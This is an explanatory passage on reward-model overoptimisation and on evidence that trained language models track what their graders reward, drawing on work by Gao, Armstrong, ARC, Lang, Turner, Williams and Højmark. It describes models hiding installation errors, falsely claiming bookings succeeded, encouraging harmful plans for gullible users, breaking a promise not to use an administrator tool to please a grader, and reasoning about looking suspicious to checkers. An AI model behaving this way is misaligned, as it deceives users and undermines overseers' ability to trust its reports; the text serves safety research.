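In the bell-curve example, more selection pushes quality steadily in one direction, but Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got better and then worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and connected it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

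The researchers needed too many measurements to pay for human verdicts, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the results. They called this score the gold reward, but it stands in for human approval, including any errors the large model picked up from its raters, so it is not a gold label.

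The gold reward rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ selection. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-c\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-c\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2c$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000.

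If the errors had been independent and random with a bell-curve distribution, the gold reward would have risen more slowly than the score the policy was optimising, but it would have kept rising instead of falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or some other process was involved.

A rare kind of overrated answer is one possibility. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right and score 2. Of the wrong answers, 99% score 0, but 1% are so convincing that they score 6. The formula for reweighting gives the following (again with invented numbers):

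| Strength of optimisation ($\lambda$) | Answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 3% |

Light optimisation mostly removes the ordinary wrong answers. Heavy optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, and the convincing wrong answers become dominant. These made up only one in 200 of the original answers, so a developer checking a sample before training could easily miss them.

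In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models gave better results, as did more data beyond about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner. Both policies are tiny by current standards. The drift penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

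The experiments cover only the errors that a reward model makes when it imitates its labeller, which here was a large reward model. A perfect copy of the large model would have shown no fall in gold reward, but it would still have favoured whatever the large model wrongly favoured. So a better reward model can prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues measured without correcting any mistake that the human raters share.

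*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models under a tighter limit on drift, relied more on simple features such as length.

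Developers also want to know how many human comparisons they need to optimise safely to a given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but did not yield an explicit law for it. The reward model's own score keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked, so to find the peak, a developer needs another source of verdicts that the training has not used.

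### Searching for the future that looks best

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) describes an extreme case of the same problem. In its thought experiment, people inspect possible futures shown to them by an AI, and the one they approve becomes real. A hostile AI could design a future that looks irresistible but conceals terrible suffering. Armstrong calls such a future a siren world.

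The argument also works without the hostile AI. If siren worlds are possible, people who search through every possible future for the most attractive one will come across them. The search will also turn up what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. He thinks a truly good future would probably lose to a marketing world, because happy people don't spend their lives proving their happiness to a hypothetical observer. If the inspectors add more checks, the search will just select a future that passes those too.

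Armstrong proposes searching less. Suppose one future in a thousand is acceptable and one in a billion is a siren world (the figures are invented). A search through 10,000 random futures will almost certainly find an acceptable one and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a siren world. A search through ten billion will almost certainly include a siren world, and people will choose it because it looks best. He suggests picking at random among futures that seem good enough, or considering only the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which leaves about 33 million futures.

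One commenter doubted that marketing worlds would arise without a hostile designer, because the things people value tend to occur together. An engineer who optimises a car for speed and efficiency will end up with an aerodynamic shape without aiming for one, and a society with excellent education and little poverty would probably have less crime. Armstrong replied that many futures may score well on both the things people check and the things they forget to check, but the future that scores highest on the first need not do well on the second. When resources are limited, the last gains in appearance have to be made at the expense of something else. He added that an AI with more control over how the inhabitants look and behave could more easily make their world look good.

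In terms of the bell-curve example, Armstrong and the commenter disagree about the correlation between looking good and being good. The commenter expects it to be positive, so that selecting futures that look better also yields futures that are better. Armstrong's argument holds only if the correlation turns negative among the very best-looking futures, though it can be positive among ordinary ones.

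Others objected that the future that looks best need not be worse than an average acceptable one. If people's approval is the best available estimate of value, the option they approve of most is still the best bet, even if another option is actually better. This is correct when the errors in approval are like independent noise, but not when a few terrible options look better than all the good ones.

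A further objection was that limited search may not be safe either. An AI whose designers almost succeeded in giving it good aims might create an attractive but terrible future, and such near misses could be more common than successes. A small random sample would then contain many bad futures that look good. A reader later asked whether carefully modelling uncertainty about values would be better than avoiding optimisation. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimisation might still be useful.

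## Habits that please and models of the judge

Optimisation can fill a policy's answers with persuasive features even if the policy has no information about who will judge them. The third premise is the stronger claim that the policy comes to represent its judge. This could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

### Three grades of representation

The weakest is a *fixed habit*, a way of answering that stays the same whoever is judging. An example is a policy that writes long answers because long answers scored well. In a loose sense its weights record a fact about the judges, but nothing inside it changes when the judge changes.

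*Cue-dependent behaviour* varies with signs of who is judging, such as a user saying she is a doctor. Training may simply have paired each sign with a style that earned approval.

A *consulted model* is the policy's internal estimate of what this particular judge will approve, and it affects which answer the policy gives.

If $x$ is the question, $c$ the cues about the judge and $y$ the answer, a policy with only fixed habits satisfies

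$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \pi(y \mid x)$$

An experimenter can test this by changing the cue about the judge and keeping the question the same. If the answers change systematically, the behaviour is not just a fixed habit. Such a change needs careful interpretation, because a shorter answer may serve an expert better. Stronger evidence would be a policy that discloses a known error to one judge but not to another.

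An experimenter can test whether a policy consults a model of the judge or only responds to cues by describing a judge unlike any in training. A policy that has only learned which style goes with which cue will use the style it learned for the most similar cue, while a policy with a model can work out what the new judge would accept. But a large stock of cues might cover many new judges too, so it also helps to look inside the network. The experimenter finds internal activity that predicts the judge's verdict, alters it without changing the prompt, and checks whether the answer changes. The alteration is necessary because most language models have probably learned what people like from the enormous amounts of human opinion in their training data, whether or not they use that information to choose answers.

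### A wrong proof before two judges

Suppose a user asks for a proof, and the policy's best attempt divides by $a-b$ in step six, which is a mistake if $a$ equals $b$. The policy can present the attempt as a polished, finished proof, or it can give a frank version that points out the gap. A hurried judge reads the opening and the conclusion, while an expert checks every step. Their approval rates (invented here) are:

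| Answer | Hurried judge approves | Expert approves |
|---|---|---|
| Polished proof | 80% | 10% |
| Frank version | 30% | 60% |

If both kinds of judge are equally common, a policy that always polishes its proofs wins approval 45% of the time, and so does one that is always frank. The policy that always polishes gives the expert the same smooth proof it gives everyone else, and the expert usually rejects it.

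A policy could give a polished answer when the user writes "I only have a minute" and a frank one when the user mentions refereeing for a journal. This policy would win approval 70% of the time. Training therefore favours switching, but only if the judges differ and the prompts give some sign of which judge will rate the answer. The reward model for InstructGPT scored a prompt and an answer with no information about which contractor had judged them, so any useful cue had to be in the prompt.

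Suppose the judge is a retired engineer who says that she checks every division but skips arguments by induction. A policy with two learned styles would treat her as either hurried or expert. A policy that uses a model of her could rewrite the proof so that the mistake falls inside an induction, where she won't look. It could also use that model to explain the induction more fully. To move the mistake on purpose, the policy must recognise it as a mistake. It can polish the proof without doing so, and AI models can fabricate an answer without recognising that they have done so.

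### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether training a model on human answers would teach it to report the truth or to report what people would believe. Their main example was a thought experiment.

In one thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage they like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the system could choose one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the swap or the tampering into account, so the information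 people need is somewhere inside it.

One remedy is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and actions, and gives that as its answer.

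| What happened | Judge's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match the judge whenever the judge is right, so they earn the same reward in those cases. When a fake fools the judge, only the human simulator matches. If 200 of 10,000 training answers contain errors of this kind, the human simulator can match all 10,000 and the direct translator only 9,800, so training favours the human simulator. This advantage depends on the errors being predictable from the footage, because random errors reduce both reporters' reward equally.

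Better answers from people don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose one person operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. The operator then provides the training answers, since she knows what she did. If she exploits one of a hundred software flaws and the observer checks for only three others, a reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers. But a reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check for all hundred could still match the operator's answers. It would fail later, when the AI used physics that no human understands. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find a similar problem if AI assistants teach the operator new science, because training could then produce a simulator of a better-informed human.

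The main objection is that the direct translator may be easier to learn. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the room, so a direct translator only needs to translate it, whereas a human simulator also needs a working imitation of human reasoning. For this reason, the three researchers found it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. They also considered ways to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data equally well.

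However, translation could be the harder task. A predictor might represent the world in concepts with no human equivalent, in which case working out what a person would think of the footage could take less computation than translating. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could still earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Language models may also start with some ability to simulate people, since they learn from text in which people say what they believe.

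The thought experiment shows that when two models would earn equal reward, the reward doesn't determine which one training produces. It doesn't show how likely a human simulator is. ARC was looking for a training method that would work in every case, so its researchers rejected a method as soon as they found one plausible way for it to fail, however improbable.

It also doesn't settle which grade of representation a policy would have. The human simulator uses a model of the judge, but a reporter with a fixed habit of answering "yes" whenever the footage shows a diamond would give the same answers in all three cases in the table. Their answers would differ only if the judges changed, for example by learning to look for a reflection that is missing from fakes.

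### Rewarding what the judge believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied a similar problem mathematically. In their model the judge sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ what the judge saw. After seeing $O(s)$, the judge assigns a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ to each possible course of events $s'$, and so values what happened at

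$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The judge's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these believed values as the scores. If the judge always sees the same thing for a given course of events, a reward model with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Training then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over what the policy does, but the judge wants a high $J$, the average of $G$.

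Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overrates what the policy did, counting zero whenever the judge doesn't overrate it, and let $\bar E^-$ be the same for underrating. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

Suppose training prefers a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the one that looks best. Replacing the best policy with the preferred one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side of the equation grows. Therefore $\bar E^+$ must rise, $\bar E^-$ must fall, or both.

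Lang and colleagues name a failure for each possibility. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if the judge overrates it more and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher. It shows *overjustification* if the judge underrates it less but $J$ is lower, meaning it gave up real value to make a better impression. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with her supervisor going through last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

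In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The judge sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command to discard error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to the installation having failed and the agent having hidden the error, and the remaining probability to the agent never having tried.

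Suppose a successful installation is worth 8, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6 (these values are invented). The hidden failure is worse because the user doesn't know there is something to fix. Suppose also that the installation works half the time and $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 25%. The judge then values a log without CUDA at $0.25 \times (-6) = -1.5$.

| What the agent does | True average value ($J$) | Average value in the judge's eyes ($J_{\text{obs}}$) |
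|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1.5 |
| Installs it normally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1.0 | 3.25 |

Installing normally is best, but training teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The judge overrates each hidden failure by 4.5 points, and these failures happen half the time, so the average overestimate, $\bar E^+$, is 2.25 points. A slightly suspicious judge would not prevent this, because the agent benefits from hiding errors until the judge rates a log without CUDA below a visible failure. With these values, that would require $p_{\text{hide}}$ to exceed 83%. In simulations with an artificial judge, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from hiding errors to installing normally exactly where their theory predicted.

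Too much suspicion causes overjustification. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation produces no message unless the agent requests a detailed log, which the judge dislikes reading. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 5, or 4 with the log. A judge who thinks that silence means success only 40% of the time values silence at 2, so the agent learns to produce the log and the true value falls from 5 to 4. Too much trust is also a problem, because skipping NumPy also produces no message. In a simulation where the judge was 90% confident that silence meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation.

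The researchers also tried telling the learning algorithm what the judge believed. In three of four simulations, this produced the best policy where ordinary training had not, although they attributed one of the three successes to luck. Knowing the judge's beliefs could not supply information missing from the comparisons. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the verdicts how the judge would value each case separately.

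In this model, the judge's beliefs do not depend on the policy. A judge who knew exactly what the policy does and reasoned perfectly would value it correctly on average, even without seeing any logs, because she would know how often a silent log concealed a failure. Real judges may learn some of this, but the policy keeps changing during training, so their beliefs may lag behind.

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require an agent to model the judge or intend to deceive. An agent can meet it through a fixed habit, such as adding `2>/dev/null` to every command regardless of who reads the log.

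### Reward and the policy's goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputed the view that a policy trained on approval will come to aim at approval. He argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defined as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

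When an action earns reward, he argues, the training algorithm changes the network so that it takes similar actions more often in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which recognised rubbish and moved the arm. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will have no trained tendency to press the button.

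One could object that training selects policies that get high reward, but Turner answers that it selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal of a maze is the only red object in it, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Evolution likewise selected for the spread of genes, but people mostly want other things. He limits the argument to a family of algorithms that includes PPO, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

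By this reasoning, when a judge approves a polished proof, training strengthens the model's tendency to polish proofs. It strengthens the model's use of an estimate of the judge's approval only if the model was already using such an estimate.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments on the essay that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should select for this over time. Lukas Finnveden added that under RLHF a policy can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will reward. In the maze, seeking red objects earns as much as seeking reward because the two always go together. Such a substitute is harder to find when people give the reward, because a policy that always aims for correct answers loses reward when the judge makes a mistake,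 and one that always aims for polish loses reward when the judge is an expert. A policy can gain more by predicting the judges' errors when those errors are more regular.

Steve Byrnes, who defended a softer version of Turner's claim, pointed out that training won't necessarily produce the policy with slightly higher reward. Regularisation, a common technique that steers training towards some networks over others that perform equally well, could favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

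Turner also argued that realistic agents will not try every possible action, and that developers can keep a reward button away from an AI early in training. These defences work less well against persuasion, because a language model makes convincing mistakes when it answers ordinary questions, and judges can reward those mistakes from the start.

In 2022, Turner argued that to become an agent's main goal, reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, before the agent knew anything about reward. He gives up this argument in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), because language models have already learned what reward is from text by the time reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously. He distinguishes them from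 models that find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program.

One commenter asked Turner why this distinction matters, except in rare cases where an AI could overwrite its reward. Another answered that developers facing a true reward optimiser would need a different safety strategy. The distinction matters less for persuasion, because a chatbot normally has no access to the number that records its reward and can raise it only by giving answers that the judge or the reward model scores highly.

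Turner's objection does not apply to fixed habits, which his account of training predicts. His account also allows for cue-dependent behaviour, because a remark such as "I only have a minute" is part of the situation in which the policy earned its reward. The objection applies mainly to the consulted model. It gives a reason to doubt that a policy will develop such a model merely because doing so would earn more reward. Even a policy that has one may not be a reward optimiser, since it could use its information about users to give them what they want. It becomes *reward-seeking* if it chooses what it expects the grader to reward even when users or developers want something else.

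Good performance in training can't show whether an AI has learned habits that please its judges or a model of the judges themselves. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats reward-seeking, context-dependent habits and unrelated long-term goals as competing explanations of the same rewarded behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that policies that behave almost identically in training can lead to very different outcomes in use. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model adapts its behaviour to the grader when the grader changes.

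Training on a wider range of tasks may favour reward-seeking, according to a comment on *Physics of RL* (2026), because a general skill improved on one task can help on others. A policy that got better at predicting its graders could earn more reward on proofs, poems and medical advice, while a habit of polishing proofs does little for the other two.

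## Evidence that trained models track what their graders reward

Two groups of researchers have changed the judge and tested whether a language model's behaviour changed too. One varied the users who rated a chatbot, and the other varied what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Both used machines as judges, so applying their results to human judges requires further argument.

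### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what a chatbot learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers get these ratings for free, whereas paid annotators are expensive. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and put it in four kinds of conversation.

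| Setting | Situation | What raised the user's rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| Booking help | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | Having done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
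| Political questions | The user asks for an opinion and hints at their own | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations, which lasted one or two turns. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then rated the policy's messages from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. For action advice, the researchers found Llama too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead.

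The researchers treated the highest-rated 1/16 of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated 1/16 as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to train the policy to make answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely. KTO works with single good and bad examples, so it doesn't need comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The updated policy then held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated the loop until the ratings stopped rising.

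KTO can only reinforce answers that the policy gives, and at first the policy rarely behaved badly outside some conversations about risky actions. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

A fixed habit is enough to explain these first results, because all the simulated users in a setting rewarded the same thing. The booking setting resembles the case of hidden installation errors that Lang and colleagues analysed, because no user can see that the booking failed. A policy that always claims success therefore does well with all of them.

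### A few gameable users

Williams and colleagues divided the users in therapy talk into two groups, because many people in real conversations about addiction or anger would value an uncomfortable truth more than encouragement. *Gameable* users gave high ratings to answers that supported their harmful plans. The others preferred answers that were kind but set boundaries. Each prompt began with a memory note that described the user as easily convinced by the chatbot if they were gameable, and as independent if they were not.

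Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and his wife. Both sent the same message, and only the character traits in the memory note differed. The policy praised the independent version for recognising the harm he was doing and offered to look into its causes, but it advised the gameable version to shout more.

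The average ratings show why a fixed habit could not have produced this result:

| Policy | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| After training with gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| After training with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The policy in the middle row had learned to support harmful plans and did so with other users too, who rated it poorly. If 2% of users were gameable, its average rating would be about 1.6, far below the untrained policy's 6.7. The policy in the last row did better than the untrained one with both groups. Its gain of 2.2 points among gameable users raises the overall average by only 0.04, so a developer who watched average satisfaction would not notice it.

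A policy often has only uncertain evidence about which kind of user it is talking to, although the memory notes were about as clear as a cue can be. Based on the first two rows, supporting a harmful plan raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable is above about 55%. When 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that high.

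The researchers then tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the memory notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to tell them apart faster than it had with notes about gullibility. In another version, there were no notes and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. The policy struggled to separate the groups after one message but did better after a second. Even when the opening messages were identical, it could learn something from the user's next reply. In these last two versions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. When half the users are gameable, even a weak cue can push the probability that a user is gameable past 55%, which may be why the policy so often treated other users as gameable.

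These results are good evidence that the policy's behaviour depends on cues when language models are the judges, but not that the policy consults a model of the judge. A liking for red does not predict what a person will approve of until training links the two, so the colour result looks like a learned pairing between a cue and a style of answer. The researchers also did not introduce a new kind of user after training to test whether the policy could predict what that user would reward.

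Policies showed uneven results when tested in settings where they had not been trained. A policy trained only on action advice also lied about bookings, and its rating in booking help rose from 2.9 to 7.7, close to the 8.3 of a policy trained on bookings. Training on political questions lowered the booking rating slightly, to 2.5. A policy that had learned to predict what users like should have improved in both cases, unless that skill was specific to the training setting. A habit of telling people that everything is fine would explain the first result just as well.

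### Attempts to clean up the feedback

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, including HH-RLHF, into every round of training. Even at up to 75% of the total, this data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, but it improved the policy's scores on standard safety tests. On one test, the policy before training produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 12% of prompts. Training on gameable users raised this to 18%, and adding HH-RLHF lowered it to 4%, though the policy with the best score still gave harmful advice. The policy trained with 2% gameable users scored 10%, slightly better than before training. None of the test prompts contained the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

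The second approach worked better. GPT-4o-mini vetoed harmful conversations so that they could not serve as good examples. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits did not add up when versions were combined.

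In booking help, the vetoes stopped the policy from claiming false successes, but it learned to discourage the booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the policy agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never find out that the tool had failed. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this behaviour, even though it was shown the error and told to treat hiding errors as deception.

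GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations in therapy talk and political questions, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) compared the problem to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive to manipulate in place. The policy did not need a model of the vetoing judge to learn harmful behaviour. Once the lies were gone from the good examples, discouraging the user was among the best-rated behaviours left.

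Some conditions in the simulations are exaggerated. The booking tool always fails, and users who take a harmful risk always enjoy it. The researchers wanted to find out whether such behaviour could emerge, and the results don't show how often it would with real users.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards. To tell the two apart, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, changed what models believed about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

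The researchers trained the model on invented documents to put a belief about the grader's preference into its weights. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a model might not believe an odd claim there, or might recognise a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that choice. The method has five steps.

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which two authorities disagree. For example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code that builds lists with comprehensions, a compact form in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops.
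2. A language model turns the description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents never show an AI model acting on these preferences, because a model trained on them might simply imitate it.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on all of these documents.
4. They train a second copy on documents from the opposite world, in which the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers comprehensions.
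5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

Let $R_1$ be the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other authority doesn't, and $R_2$ the rate when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. The researchers use log-odds because a feature already in 95% of programs can increase by at most 5 percentage points, however strongly the model responds.

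The method needs two opposing authorities because a model that learns what one authority wants may assume that another wants the same. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model might follow the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it. Giving the model documents in which users want the opposite of what the grader wants rules out that explanation.

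Højmark and colleagues mostly used coding choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the European law. The law served as a control because it should have little influence on a programming model.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority every time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which had moved the model towards users from an original that already favoured the grader. That is plausible,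 but it means the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for identifying which authority a single model obeys.

### Keeping or breaking a promise

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints saved during a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 released to the public. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whichever authority opposed it. Their choices between users, leadership and the European law changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, and on one set the preference for the grader over users probably fell.

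A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model could finish a programming task only by using a tool that required administrator rights, but a supervisor granted those rights only if the model promised never to use the tool. The model could then either keep the promise and admit that it couldn't do the task, or break the promise and finish. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that insisted on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership insisted on finishing the task.

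| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages. Believing that a grader rewarded finishing doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70.

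The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. Documents stating that OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty therefore made almost no difference, whereas documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

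Later checkpoints might favour the grader more only because they are better at remembering and using the documents. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the later ones brought up the documents more often while working. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the coding-style analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. Later checkpoints still favoured the grader more, though the restriction left very few answers from the early checkpoint (at most 1.1% on ten of the task sets). The increase also remained when they compared answers with equally long reasoning. They did not test whether late checkpoints would favour the grader over another authority closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

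These results support the claim that the policy represents its automated grader in the strongest sense, as a consulted model. The grader's preference about quotation marks existed only in the invented documents, so the policy could not have picked up a matching habit in training. It had to use information about the grader to choose what to write. The increase during the run also counts against Turner's doubt that a policy will come to use such information merely because it earns more reward. But the researchers supplied the information. The experiment shows that the late checkpoint acts on information about what its grader rewards. It does not show how much accurate information of this kind the checkpoint had gathered in training.

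### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass without doing the intended work, and both had learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python tasks. When the grader's preference switched between loops and comprehensions, the original gpt-oss-120b's use of comprehensions shifted towards the grader's choice by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points.

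The documents didn't mention how these models cheated. Learning only a few specific tricks wouldn't explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader, so they had apparently learned something more general. The 33 and 86 points come from one coding feature on one set of short tasks, though most of the other comparisons also showed an increase.

Højmark and colleagues caution that the evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models. Training on the documents may also have had effects besides instilling the intended belief. The researchers had to adjust their procedure many times before it worked reliably, so if a new model showed no effect, they could not tell whether it was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to instill the belief. They also compared only four authorities, and a model might be influenced more by one they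 left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

### What models write about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight that lies outside the task's own story. Højmark and colleagues report that the two researchers found more metagaming as the same o3 run went on.

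Anthropic described similar reasoning in its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Højmark and colleagues cite three of them:

- In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model reasons that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
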